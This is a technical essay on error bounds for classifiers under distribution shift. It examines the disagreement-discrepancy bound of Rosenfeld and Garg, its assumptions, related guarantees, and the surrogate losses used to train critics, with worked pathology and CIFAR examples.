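The training gap is never negative, so imperfect training always lowers the bound. Suppose training in the example stops at the threshold critic that assigns 1 to everything below 0.2. This critic's discrepancy is 0.3, so the bound drops from 0.5 to 0.3. Under the labels in the middle row, the true error is 0.5, so a bound of 0.5 would have been valid but 0.3 is too low. *On the Bayes Inconsistency* proves that with more than two classes, maximising Rosenfeld and Garg's surrogate can fail to find the best critic, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted class.

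The class gap is positive when even the best critic in H has a smaller disagreement discrepancy than the true labels, and Assumption 3.3 is that this does not happen. Assumption 3.5 is that the training gap and the class gap add up to at most zero, so a negative class gap can make up for a poorly trained critic. For example, if the true labels match ĥ on the whole target, as in the first row, the class gap is −0.5 and Assumption 3.5 holds for any training gap up to 0.5.

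More data cannot close a positive class gap. In the last row of the table, 10,000 examples on each side would give a bound of about 0.53 with the best critic, and unlimited data would lower it to 0.50, further from the true error of 1. The probability of a violation does not depend on δ in this case. A team also can't tell from a small discrepancy whether ĥ copes well with the shift, the training went badly or the class is too small.

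### Whether the assumption merely restates the bound

Rosenfeld and Garg point out that Assumption 3.5 is equivalent to the bound, up to sampling terms. One could object that the theorem is therefore circular. In the same way, one could assume that a shift adds at most seven percentage points of error, and conclude that a classifier with 5% source error has at most 12% target error.

Rosenfeld and Garg reply that no bound is possible without assumptions. People who trust an estimator because it did well in past experiments are also assuming that whatever made it work will hold for the next shift, and they usually can't say what that was. The critic assumption is simple enough to state and think about, so users can foresee some cases where it will fail. Rosenfeld and Garg's example is domain-adversarial training, which makes source and target features hard to tell apart and so also limits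 how large a discrepancy any critic can reach.

This reply seems right but incomplete. The theorem's only mathematical content beyond the identity is its sampling term, so its value depends on whether the assumption is easier to judge than the error itself. Sometimes it is, because the assumption follows from conditions that one can consider without knowing the error, such as y* belonging to H, or some function in H having low error on both distributions. The assumption also led to a warning about a whole family of training methods, which the experiments supported. The arbitrary assumption of seven percentage points has neither advantage.

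But a warning about training methods does not help a hospital whose classifier was trained in the ordinary way. To check the critic assumption, the hospital would need Δ(ĥ, y*), which requires target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg criticise rival estimators for relying on *calibration* on the target, meaning that the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy there, because nobody can check this without labels. Their own assumption cannot be checked without labels either, but it has the advantage of being one-sided. It is an inequality and can hold by a wide margin, whereas an estimator is accurate only if its underlying condition holds approximately as an equality.

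The equivalence is also useful to researchers who do have target labels, because it lets them test the assumption after the fact. Rosenfeld and Garg run the proof of the theorem in the other direction. If Assumption 3.5 is false, the measured target error will rarely fall far below the measured bound. So if

ε̂_T(ĥ) ≤ ε̂_S(ĥ) + Δ̂(ĥ, h′) − √[ 2(n_S + n_T) log(1/δ) / (n_S n_T) ],

one can conclude that the assumption holds, with probability at most δ of being misled. The margin is larger than the theorem's sampling term because each target example now enters twice, once through the error of ĥ and once through its disagreement with the critic.

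They applied this test with δ = 10⁻⁶ to classifiers trained without domain-adversarial methods, on shifts with at least 500 target examples. The assumption passed in 55.7% of cases with critics on the features and in 25.7% with critics on the logits. The remaining cases are not evidence against the assumption, because the test is demanding. With 10,000 source and 500 target examples, the margin is 0.24, so a bound that exceeds the true error by 20 percentage points would usually not pass. The lower figure for logits fits the argument about restricting the class, because a smaller class gives tighter bounds, which are harder to prove valid.

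### Guarantees when the class contains the true labelling

A stronger assumption, that y* belongs to a known class C, makes it possible to prove results about target error without assuming anything else about the shift. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies two-class problems in which the algorithm may abstain. The algorithm takes labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, and returns a classifier and a rule for when to abstain. The paper proves that for any source and any target, with high probability, the algorithm rarely abstains on the source and rarely gives wrong answers on the target.

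Their algorithm, Rejectron, relies on what Rosenfeld and Garg would call critics. It first trains a classifier h on the source labels. Then it searches C for a function c that maximises

(disagreement with h on the target examples not yet rejected) − Λ · (disagreement with h on the source examples).

With n examples on each side, the weight Λ is n + 1, so a single disagreement on the source outweighs any gain on the target. If the best value exceeds a tolerance ε, the algorithm abstains from then on wherever c and h disagree and repeats the search. Otherwise, it stops. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the target examples, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

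Few errors remain when the search ends. Since y* belongs to C, h can fit the source sample perfectly, and y* then agrees with h there. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the target examples, counting only those not yet rejected, y* would score above ε and the search could not have ended. Assumption 3.3 holds for the same reason when y* belongs to H.

If C is the class of thresholds in the one-dimensional example, Rejectron rejects nothing, because any threshold that agrees with ĥ on a large source sample must have its cut-off close to 0.5 and so also agrees with ĥ on the whole target. If y* is a threshold, Rejectron therefore makes no mistakes on the target, which is a much stronger result than the Dis² bound of 0.5. But if the true labels are those in the middle row of the table, y* is not in C, and Rejectron is wrong on half the target, while the Dis² bound is still valid.

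The guarantee has other costs. Goldwasser and colleagues cannot promise a low rate of abstention on the target. They show only that it exceeds the rate on the source by at most the total variation distance, so between two hospitals the algorithm might abstain on nearly every patch. The number of examples needed also grows with the *VC dimension* d of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. With n examples on each side, the target error is at most 2ε* and the source abstention rate at most ε*, where

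ε* = √[8d ln(2n) / n] + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, ε* is about 0.10, which limits the target error to 0.20. With linear functions of 512 features, d is 513, ε* is about 0.71, and the guarantee is vacuous. A better analysis could improve the constants, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can do better than a multiple of √(d/n).

A class that is only slightly wrong can still lead to much larger errors. If the best function in C has error η on both source and target, no algorithm can guarantee that its errors and abstentions together stay below a certain multiple of √η. When η is 1%, √η is 10%.

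Each round of Rejectron also requires finding the function in C that makes the fewest errors on a relabelled dataset. Goldwasser and colleagues assume a routine for this, and researchers believe that the general task takes more than polynomial time even for quite simple classes. Klivans and colleagues sought guarantees with provably fast algorithms. In their model, the algorithm either accepts the whole target and returns a classifier, or rejects it and returns nothing. If it accepts, the classifier's target error is at most ε with high probability. It must also accept, with high probability, whenever source and target inputs have the same distribution, which rules out an algorithm that always rejects. It need not accept a target that has shifted.

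One of their methods compares *moments*, the averages of products of up to k input coordinates. It rejects if any target moment differs noticeably from the corresponding source moment. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the labelled source data and classifies by the polynomial's sign. If the moments match, a polynomial that fits well on the source also fits well on the target. Features that reveal the hospital as clearly as pathology models' features do would probably fail this test.

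The running times depend heavily on the class, and each result requires the source inputs to follow a particular type of distribution. In the table, d is now the number of input dimensions. Õ gives an upper limit on growth, ignoring logarithmic factors, and Ω gives a lower limit.

| Class of labellings | Source inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, boundary through the origin | Log-concave, such as Gaussian | Polynomial in d/ε |
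| Any linear, labels fit exactly | Gaussian | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| Any linear, labels fit approximately | Gaussian | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform on strings of ±1 | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Convex sets | Gaussian | At least 2^Ω(d) |

With 512 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the expression for linear labellings that fit only approximately comes to about 512¹⁰⁰ steps, ignoring the hidden factors. For convex sets, learning without a shift needs far less than the lower limit in the table, so the excess comes from having to certify the target.

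When no function in the class fits both distributions perfectly, the error guarantee becomes a multiple of λ plus ε, where λ is the joint error from the classical bound. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on λ. To compute the guarantee, a hospital would again need target labels to measure λ.

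## The argument that the true labels are no worse than the best critic

Rosenfeld and Garg do not prove the critic assumption, but they give reasons to expect it to hold. Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. The true labelling is fixed, and nobody chose it to make ĥ fail on the target.
2. The network's features are good enough for some linear function of them to come close to the true labels on the target.
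3. So some linear critic should imply at least as large a gap between source and target error as the real one.

If premise 2 held exactly, y* would be a linear function of the features. The assumption would then hold for the best critic, and premise 1 would be unnecessary. In practice premise 2 can hold only approximately, so the argument needs both premises, and the third step is a judgement about what is likely.

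### The drawing and the principle of simple labellings

The drawing of circles and squares illustrates this judgement. Its first classifier is the line with the widest margin between the source classes, and linear critics reach a discrepancy of only about 0.5 against it. Some labelling makes all of this classifier's target answers wrong, but its boundary can't be a straight line, and Rosenfeld and Garg call it possible but rather unlikely. They find a simpler bad case plausible, in which the labelling makes about half the target answers wrong, and this agrees with the bound.

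In the first preprint, Rosenfeld and Garg turned this into a principle. If every reasonably simple labelling that approximately fits the source labels would give the classifier a low target error, then a low error is more likely than a very complex true labelling. The conference version omits the principle but keeps a shorter statement of the same idea.

The connection to the bound is easy to derive. Suppose that a function f in H matches the true labels on the whole source. Then ĥ disagrees with f on the source exactly where ĥ is wrong, so ε_S(ĥ, f) = ε_S(ĥ), and

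ε_S(ĥ) + Δ(ĥ, f) = ε_T(ĥ, f).

The right-hand side is the target error that ĥ would have if f were the true labelling. The best critic's discrepancy is at least Δ(ĥ, f), so the bound holds whenever the true labelling is a linear function that fits the source. If f is wrong on a small share of the source, the bound can fall short by at most that share.

The true labelling might still not be simple in this sense. The principle is a reason to prefer one explanation to another, but it doesn't give the probability of either. "Simple" also means linear in the features of one network. Whether a patch contains tumour does not depend on the network, but the same labelling may be nearly linear in one network's features and far from linear in another's. The principle therefore depends on premise 2.

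### Labels can be harmful without anyone choosing them to be

In support of premise 1, Rosenfeld and Garg remark in a footnote that if the true labelling were the worst case, target accuracy would be exactly 0%, and ask when that ever happens. This shows at most that y* is not the worst of all possible labellings. The critic assumption compares y* with the worst labelling in H, which may be much milder. Suppose the worst possible labelling would raise the error by 95 percentage points, the true labelling by 30, and the best linear critic's labelling by 20. The true labels are then far from the worst case, but the assumption fails.

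Training also gives the true labelling y* an advantage over the critics, because the developers fitted ĥ to y* on the source and the two already agree on most of it. If the source error is 5%, y* loses only five points of discrepancy there, whereas a linear critic may have to give up much more agreement on the source to disagree on the target. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that ĥ depends on y* and the source, and that Δ(ĥ, y*) may be large under a large shift. They argue that y* was not chosen afterwards to exploit the weaknesses of ĥ. That is true, but a shift can expose a classifier's weaknesses even when nobody chose the labels to exploit them.

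An accuracy of 0% does occur on artificial data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed a harder image, such as a car or a truck, which determined the class. In one version of the training data the digit always matched the class, and the networks learned to rely on it alone. The test images included groups in which the halves did not match, and accuracy on the worst group was 0%. If the target consisted only of that group, the true labels would be the worst possible ones for the network. The dataset was designed to expose such shortcuts, but nobody adjusted its labels based on a trained network. As a real example, Kirichenko and colleagues cite networks meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays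 that relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital.

Premise 1 is more persuasive as a claim about search, because the critic is chosen to disagree with ĥ on the target and y* is not. With a thousand features, a linear critic has many ways to disagree, and the best may well have a discrepancy far larger than the real increase in error. Rosenfeld and Garg state the premise in this form, for a "sufficiently expressive" class. But the argument then depends on the size of H, so each restriction of H that tightens the bound also weakens this reason for trusting it.

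### What researchers found when they retrained the last layer

Rosenfeld and Garg cite three studies for premise 2. All three kept a trained network's features fixed and fitted a new linear layer to them, so the new classifiers belong to the same class as a critic that takes those features as input. The studies differ in the labels they used and the kind of shift they tested.

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained networks on datasets in which some classes are much more common than others, such as ImageNet-LT, whose 1,000 classes have between 5 and 1,280 images each. They then retrained the last layer on the same training set, drawing each class equally often. On test sets with equal numbers per class, this did better than more elaborate methods designed for rare classes. Rescaling each class's weights, with no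 further training, also worked well. The result is stronger than premise 2 requires, because the new layer needed no target labels. However, only the class frequencies changed between training and testing, so the study gives little reason to expect the same result when the images themselves look different, as they do at a hospital that uses another stain.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested a harder change. Their main example, Waterbirds, consists of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, and an ordinarily trained network relies heavily on the background. They retrained the last layer on a small labelled set in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CivilComments, where the task is recognising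 toxic online comments about various groups of people, it rose from 55.6% to 70.1%. So the Waterbirds networks had learned features that distinguish the birds, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background.

A new linear layer could not recover the class with high accuracy when the shortcut matched the class in every training image and the real feature was much harder to learn, as with digits and vehicles. It could when the bottom half showed digits or clothing instead, even with a perfect shortcut.

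Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) came closest to testing premise 2 directly, in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*. Rosenfeld also worked on the bound. They used benchmarks whose images come from several domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. They trained a network on all domains but one, froze its features, and fitted a linear layer using labels from every domain, including the one left out. On other images from the left-out domain, the resulting classifier was 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best methods that had no access to that domain. Its accuracy was usually close to that of an entire network trained on all the domains, but about five points lower on a few of them.

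This is good evidence that the features carry over to new domains, but it supports premise 2 only indirectly, because Rosenfeld and colleagues compared the linear layer with a fully trained network, whereas premise 2 compares a linear function with the true labels. If the full network errs on 30% of a difficult domain, a linear layer that matches it errs on 30% too. The networks also learned from several domains at once, which may make features more general. In the tests of Dis², some sources are a single domain, such as product photographs in the Office-Home benchmark.

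The result also depended on training the network for the task. When Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the same linear layer to features from general pretraining, without further training on the benchmark's domains, it did not reliably do well. The study therefore gives no support for premise 2 when developers fit a small classifier to the frozen features of a foundation model, as they can in pathology.

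A further doubt comes from realistic medical data, to which Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied Kirichenko and colleagues' method in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*. They found that the method can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations. We therefore can't assume that the results on birds and backgrounds hold for medical data. Premise 2 could still be true, because some other linear function of the features might do better than the one that retraining found.

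More recent work on the bound has not added new support for premise 2. *ODD*, from 2025, again restricts the critic to linear functions of features or logits, and for the features cites the same two studies from 2022. The 2025 studies of pathology foundation models bear on the premise only indirectly. De Jong and colleagues found that the features strongly encode the medical centre, but a linear function could give that information no weight. In the later comparison of twenty models, correcting the stain and the features did not remove the drop between centres. This result is less encouraging for the premise, although such correction is not the same as fitting a linear layer with labels from the new centre.

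### From features to logits

All this evidence concerns features, but Rosenfeld and Garg mainly report bounds that use critics on the logits. Each logit is a linear function of the features, so every linear function of the logits is also a linear function of the features. The reverse is not true, so a critic restricted to the logits may be unable to represent a good linear function of the features.

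This can happen on Waterbirds. To recover from the shortcut, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the last layer with a new one trained on the features, but a critic on the logits has only the old layer's output. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that each logit is approximately the sum of a part due to the bird and a part due to the background. With two classes, the critic receives two such sums per image and generally can't separate the parts. If one logit is nearly the negative of the other, the critic can do little more than choose a threshold on a single number.

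The loss is likely to be smaller with more classes, because there are more logits. A tumour classifier is the least favourable case, since it reduces perhaps a thousand features to two logits.

Rosenfeld and Garg also argue for the logits by citing findings that the features of trained networks have a small *effective rank*, often not much more than the number of classes, so most of the variation among inputs lies along a few directions in feature space. They infer that the logits should contain most of the features' information about source and target. This is reasonable for information that accounts for much of the variation. But a direction along which source images hardly vary may be the one that matters at a new hospital, and the old last layer was not trained to preserve it. When Rosenfeld and Garg instead restricted the critic to the few directions with the most variation, the bounds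 eventually became invalid. The main evidence for using logits is therefore the bound's performance in tests, and the retraining studies add little to it.

### How much premise 2 guarantees by itself

Suppose that some function f in H differs from the true labelling on a share η_S of the source and a share η_T of the target. Comparing ĥ with f instead of y* can change the result only on inputs where f and y* differ. Therefore

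ε_T(ĥ, y*) ≤ ε_T(ĥ, f) + η_T and ε_S(ĥ, y*) ≥ ε_S(ĥ, f) − η_S.

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

Δ(ĥ, y*) ≤ Δ(ĥ, f) + η_S + η_T ≤ Δ(ĥ, h*) + η_S + η_T.

So the real gap can exceed the best critic's gap by at most η_S + η_T. For the best possible f, this sum is the joint error λ in the classical bound.

If η_S = 2% and η_T = 15%, which most people would call a good linear approximation under a large shift, the critic assumption could still fail by 17 points. If ĥ has a source error of 5% and a target error of 33%, the real gap is 28 points, but the best critic may reach only 11 points. The bound would then be 16% before the sampling term, less than half the true target error.

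This worst case requires f to be wrong in the least helpful places. With two classes, one can calculate the shortfall of f exactly:

Δ(ĥ, y*) − Δ(ĥ, f) = (a − b) + (c − d),

where

- a is the share of the target on which f and ĥ are both wrong,
- b is the share of the target on which only f is wrong,
- c is the share of the source on which only f is wrong,
- d is the share of the source on which f and ĥ are both wrong.

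Here a + b = η_T and c + d = η_S. Suppose f shares ĥ's mistakes on 10% of the target, makes its own mistakes on another 5%, and makes only its own mistakes on 2% of the source. The shortfall is then 10 − 5 + 2 = 7 points. Shared mistakes on the target increase the shortfall because f agrees with ĥ where it should disagree. Such mistakes are likely, since both functions use the same features and will tend to have trouble with the same images.

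We can use Kirichenko and colleagues' results to check roughly how large η_S + η_T is in practice. The source is the training mixture, the target is the group on which the original network did worst, and the retrained layer is one candidate for f. In the table, the possible shortfall is the sum of the two error columns. Given premise 2 alone, the critic assumption could fail by at most this amount. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, and the MultiNLI task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it.

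| Dataset | Source error of retrained layer (η_S) | Its worst-group error (limit on η_T) | Possible shortfall | Real gap of original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5.8% | 7.1% | 12.9 points | 23.2 points |
| CelebA | 8.7% | 11.7% | 20.4 points | 48.4 points |
| MultiNLI | 17.9% | 25.3% | 43.2 points | 16.9 points |
| CivilComments | 12.8% | 29.9% | 42.7 points | 36.5 points |

Premise 2 guarantees that the best critic on the features reaches a discrepancy of at least 23.2 − 12.9 = 10.3 points on Waterbirds and 28 points on CelebA. On the two text datasets, the possible shortfall is larger than the real gap, so premise 2 guarantees no positive discrepancy. These calculations may overstate the possible shortfall, because a layer fitted specifically to the source and one group could have lower errors. They also concern the worst group, which makes the shift severe. Even so, retraining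 can succeed by the standards of its field and still leave the argument dependent mostly on premise 1.

Premise 1 can make up the difference only if H contains another function whose discrepancy exceeds that of f by at least that much. Such a function may well exist when H is large, but neither the retraining studies nor the absence of an adversary shows that it does.

### When the labelling itself changes

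So far, source and target have shared one labelling. Now suppose the old hospitals count a patch as tumour if its central region contains any tumour, while the new hospital uses a revised criterion that excludes very small clusters of cells. To isolate the effect of the labelling change, suppose also that the patients, scanners and stains are the same, so source and target inputs have the same distribution.

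If the labelling criterion is revised but the distribution of inputs stays the same, any two classifiers disagree equally often on source and target. Every critic therefore has a discrepancy of 0, and the bound equals the source error plus the sampling term. If ĥ errs on 5% of patches under the old criterion, 10,000 source and 10,000 target examples give a bound of about 8.4%. But if the revision changes the labels of 8% of patches, all of which ĥ classified correctly before, ĥ's target error is 13%. More data would only lower the bound towards 5%, and a larger class of critics would not help either, because the revision does not affect the inputs.

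*ODD* gives a version of the bound for this situation, with separate labellings y_S for the source and y_T for the target. Let f be the function in H with the lowest sum of source error under y_S and target error under y_T. That lowest sum is λ. The proof follows the classical one, with Δ(ĥ, f) in place of half the divergence:

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_T(ĥ, f) + ε_T(f) = ε_S(ĥ, f) + Δ(ĥ, f) + ε_T(f) ≤ ε_S(ĥ) + Δ(ĥ, f) + λ.

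If the critic h′ has at least as large a discrepancy as f, then with probability at least 1 − δ

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε̂_S(ĥ) + Δ̂(ĥ, h′) + sampling term + λ.

In the example, f must contradict either the old or the new criterion on each patch whose label changed. Source and target have the same inputs, so λ is at least 8% for any class H. The bound is therefore at least 13% before the sampling term, and it is valid.

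The condition on the critic is much weaker here than in Rosenfeld and Garg's theorem. The best critic always satisfies it because f belongs to H, so it can fail only if the critic is poorly trained. λ now accounts for all the uncertainty about the true labels. With a shared labelling, λ is the smallest possible η_S + η_T, and this version of the bound follows from premise 2 without premise 1.

*ODD* then sets λ to zero on the grounds that source and target share a labelling in most practical cases. But a shared labelling makes λ zero only if some function in H matches it on both distributions. In the interleaved-points example, the labelling was shared and λ was still close to 1. Dropping λ in such a case requires returning to the assumption about y* itself, which needs premise 1.

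A hospital that knows a criterion has been revised can estimate the effect by having pathologists apply the new criterion to a sample of old patches and measuring the share of labels that change. The hospital could add this share to the bound if the affected kind of patch is no more common in the new data than in the old. Estimating λ itself requires labelled target examples, and the sampling term would have to grow to allow for the extra uncertainty. With those labels, the hospital could measure the error of ĥ directly.

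## Training a critic to disagree

A critic that misses the maximum makes the bound too low, and this can't be detected from the bound alone. Marchant and colleagues tabulate an example in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*. The classifier sorts small photographs into the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and the target data are heavily pixelated versions of such photographs. Critics trained in three ways gave bounds of 28%, 48% and 77%, while the true error was 32%. Without labels, a team would probably choose the 28% bound because it is the tightest, but it is the only invalid one.

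### Why training needs a surrogate

A small change to the critic's weights usually changes none of its predictions, so the number of disagreements stays the same. The gradient of this count is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient methods can't use it to train the critic. They need a surrogate loss that changes smoothly with the critic's class scores.

For a given input, let s be the critic's score for the class that ĥ predicts, and s̄ the average of its scores for the other K − 1 classes. Let q be the probability that the critic gives to ĥ's class, which is e^s divided by the sum of the corresponding terms for all K classes. Critics are trained to minimise

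L(h′) = average of −log q over the source + average of a disagreement loss over the target.

The source term is the usual cross-entropy loss with ĥ's predictions in place of labels, and it falls towards zero as q approaches 1. Researchers agree on this term but have proposed several versions of the target term. With two classes, cross-entropy with the label flipped is enough. With K > 2 classes, the critic can disagree with ĥ in K − 1 ways, and the proposed losses treat these differently.

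### Four disagreement losses

Chuang and colleagues reversed the sign of cross-entropy and minimised log q, which has no lower bound. If a critic agrees with ĥ on 99 of 100 target inputs, its average loss can still fall without limit as it disagrees more strongly on the last one.

To get sets of models that make different mistakes, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2023) used a loss that Rosenfeld and Garg write as log(1 + e^s / R), where R is the sum of the exponentiated scores of the other classes. This equals −log(1 − q), because R divided by the sum over all classes is 1 − q. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023) averaged −log of the probabilities of the other classes. This average is smallest when those classes share all the probability equally.

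Rosenfeld and Garg proposed training the critic on target inputs with the loss log(1 + exp(s − s̄)) / log 2, where s is the critic's score for the class ĥ predicts and s̄ is the average of its scores for the other classes. They wanted a loss that is convex in the scores and never smaller than the error it replaces, which is 1 if the critic agrees with ĥ on an input and 0 if it disagrees.

| Loss | Formula | Convex in the scores? | Bounds the count from above? |
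|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | log q | No, concave | No |
| Pagliardini and colleagues | −log(1 − q) | Only if K = 2 | Only if K = 2, after division by log 2 |
| Ginsberg and colleagues | average of −log of the other probabilities | Yes | Yes, after division by log K |
| Rosenfeld and Garg | log(1 + exp(s − s̄)) / log 2 | Yes | Yes |

Convexity is useful when the critic is linear. Its scores are then linear in its weights, so if both terms of L are convex in the scores, L is convex in the weights, and gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. Pagliardini and colleagues' loss isn't convex in the scores when K > 2. Two critics that each strongly prefer a different wrong class can both have a very low loss, while a critic with the average of their scores has a higher one.

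The upper bound also guarantees a minimum discrepancy. If the source loss is at least the rate of disagreement on the source data, and the target loss is at least the rate of agreement on the target data, then the measured discrepancy is at least 1 − L, so lowering L raises this minimum. Rosenfeld and Garg state this for cross-entropy divided by log K. With more than two classes, that divisor is too large, because a critic can disagree with ĥ while still giving ĥ's class almost half the probability. Dividing by log 2 would work. In practice they used plain cross-entropy, which often led to a higher discrepancy.

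Comparing ĥ's class with an average has a drawback. A critic that disagrees about a photograph of a dog will typically give a high score to one similar class, such as wolf, and low scores to aeroplanes and ships. Suppose there are ten classes, and critic A scores one other class 5 points above ĥ's class and the remaining eight 3 points below it. Critic B gives ĥ's class a probability of 0.2 and divides the rest equally among the other nine. Only A disagrees with ĥ, so A should have the lower loss. Leaving out constant factors, the losses are as follows.

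| Loss | Critic A (disagrees) | Critic B (agrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | −5.01 | −1.61 |
| Pagliardini and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Ginsberg and colleagues | 7.12 | 2.42 |
| Rosenfeld and Garg | 2.23 | 1.18 |

The last two losses favour the critic that agrees because they penalise A for its low scores on the eight irrelevant classes, although those scores don't affect its prediction.

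### The comparison of 2023

Rosenfeld and Garg trained critics with their own loss, Chuang and colleagues' loss, and Pagliardini and colleagues' loss, using the same settings and random seeds. Chuang and colleagues' loss gave a much lower discrepancy than the others, as expected of a loss with no lower limit. The other two were close on average, though Pagliardini and colleagues' loss reached very high discrepancies on some shifts. In a paired test, which compares the losses shift by shift, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss had the higher average, with p = 0.024 on the training data and p = 0.009 on held-out data.

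These p-values are probably too small, because many of the shifts share a dataset and are not independent. The result is also only an average, so it may not hold for the particular shift a team faces. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore suggest that a team with enough data train critics with both losses and use held-out data to choose between them.

### Where the surrogate's best critic wrongly agrees

Marchant and colleagues asked whether minimising L maximises the discrepancy when data is unlimited and the critic can be any function. They call a surrogate *Bayes consistent* if, for every source and target, any sequence of critics whose surrogate loss approaches its minimum has a discrepancy that approaches its maximum. They proved that Rosenfeld and Garg's surrogate is not Bayes consistent when there are more than two classes.

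An unrestricted critic can choose its scores separately at each input, so we can examine one input at a time. Let r = p_S(x) / p_T(x) be the ratio of the source density to the target density there. Marchant and colleagues leave out the constant 1/log 2. After division by p_T(x), the input's contribution to the surrogate is then

r · (−log q) + log(1 + exp(s − s̄)).

This expression is convex and treats all the other classes alike, so they have equal scores at its minimum. Write u for the difference between s and their common score. The contribution becomes

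g(u) = r · log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−u)) + log(1 + e^u).

The critic agrees with ĥ if u is positive and disagrees if u is negative. Since g is convex, its slope at u = 0, where all scores are equal, shows on which side the minimum lies:

g′(0) = 1/2 − r(K − 1)/K.

If the slope is positive, the minimum is at a negative u, and the critic disagrees. If the slope is negative, the critic agrees. The change comes at

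r = K / (2K − 2).

But the best unrestricted critic, as derived earlier, disagrees wherever r is below 1. So when r is between K/(2K − 2) and 1, the surrogate's best critic agrees with ĥ when it should disagree. The lower end of this range is 0.75 for three classes and 0.56 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of classes grows. For two classes it is 1, so the range is empty and the tumour classifier is unaffected. With Ginsberg and colleagues' loss, the range starts at 1/(K − 1), which is only 0.11 for ten classes.

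To complete the proof, Marchant and colleagues show that inside this range every critic whose surrogate loss is close enough to the minimum must also agree with the classifier. So if inputs in this range have positive probability, minimising the surrogate will miss part of the discrepancy, however well it is done.

Suppose there are ten classes and 20% of the target lies on inputs where r = 0.6. The same inputs then make up 12% of the source. Disagreeing on all of them would add 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08 to the discrepancy, but the critic that maximizes the surrogate agrees on them and adds nothing. A bound that should have been 33% is therefore 25%. If the whole target consisted of such inputs, the best critic would have a discrepancy of 0.40 and the surrogate's critic would have 0, so the bound would equal the source error.

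The preference for the wrong answer can be slight. In this example, the surrogate's best critic gives ĥ's class a probability of 11.2% and each of the others 9.9%. A critic trained on finite data could easily agree or disagree with ĥ. The theorem describes perfect training and does not predict how much discrepancy a real critic will lose.

The range also depends on how L weights its two terms. Multiplying the target loss by w makes the critic change its answer at r = wK/(2K − 2). Rosenfeld and Garg's definition includes the factor 1/log 2, about 1.44, which would move the change to r = 0.80 for ten classes and r = 1.44 for two. With two classes, the critic would then disagree on some inputs where it should agree. Setting w = 2(K − 1)/K, which is 1.8 for ten classes, puts the change at r = 1 for any number of classes and keeps the surrogate convex. Neither paper reports trying this weight.

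### The replacement loss

Marchant and colleagues instead replaced the target loss with −log(1 − q). They present it as new, but it is the same function as Pagliardini and colleagues' loss. At a single input the surrogate is now

−r · log q − log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = r/(1 + r). This is below one half if r < 1 and above one half if r > 1. The loss doesn't depend on how the critic divides the remaining probability among the other classes, and the true disagreement count doesn't reward any particular division either. Marchant and colleagues conclude that the critic disagrees exactly when r is below 1, and that the surrogate is consistent for any number of classes.

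The argument is correct for two classes but has a gap for more. A critic with q above one half always agrees with ĥ, but with more than two classes, a critic with q below one half may also agree, because ĥ's class can have the highest probability without having a majority. At r = 0.6, the minimum is at q = 0.375. With ten classes, a critic that puts the remaining 0.625 on one other class disagrees with ĥ, while a critic that spreads it evenly over the other nine gives each about 0.07 and agrees. Both critics reach the minimum of the surrogate, but only the first maximises the discrepancy. Under Marchant and colleagues' own definition, every critic that approaches the minimum must also approach the maximum discrepancy, so the theorem does not hold as stated for more than two classes.

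The new loss is still better in one respect, because at least one of the critics that minimise it always maximises the discrepancy. With Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, none does if the target has inputs in the problematic range. Training with the new loss may also tend to find a critic that maximises the discrepancy. On a target input, its gradient raises the other classes' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable of them rises most, whereas the gradient of Rosenfeld and Garg's loss raises them all equally.

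### The re-run

Marchant and colleagues repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments with the original code and both losses. They tested 130 combinations of shift and model from 11 image datasets, with classifiers trained by five methods and linear critics on the logits. Nobody can compute the true maximum discrepancy, so they compared the discrepancy each loss reached with the higher of the two. The new loss reached the higher value in almost 80% of the combinations, whereas two equally good losses would each do so about half the time. A signed-rank test gave p = 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹.

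They ran a second set of tests on eight datasets, using only ordinarily trained classifiers. This time they also included Ginsberg and colleagues' loss, and they trained 30 critics from random starting points in each case. On unmodified target data, the new loss gave the highest discrepancy of the three losses in 87.5% of cases. The table shows four of these. CIFAR-100 is a similar dataset with 100 classes.

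| Target | Ginsberg and colleagues' loss | Rosenfeld and Garg's loss | New loss | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected images | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, pixelated | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 32% |
| CIFAR-10, altered colour saturation | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 9% |
| CIFAR-100, altered contrast | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 33% |

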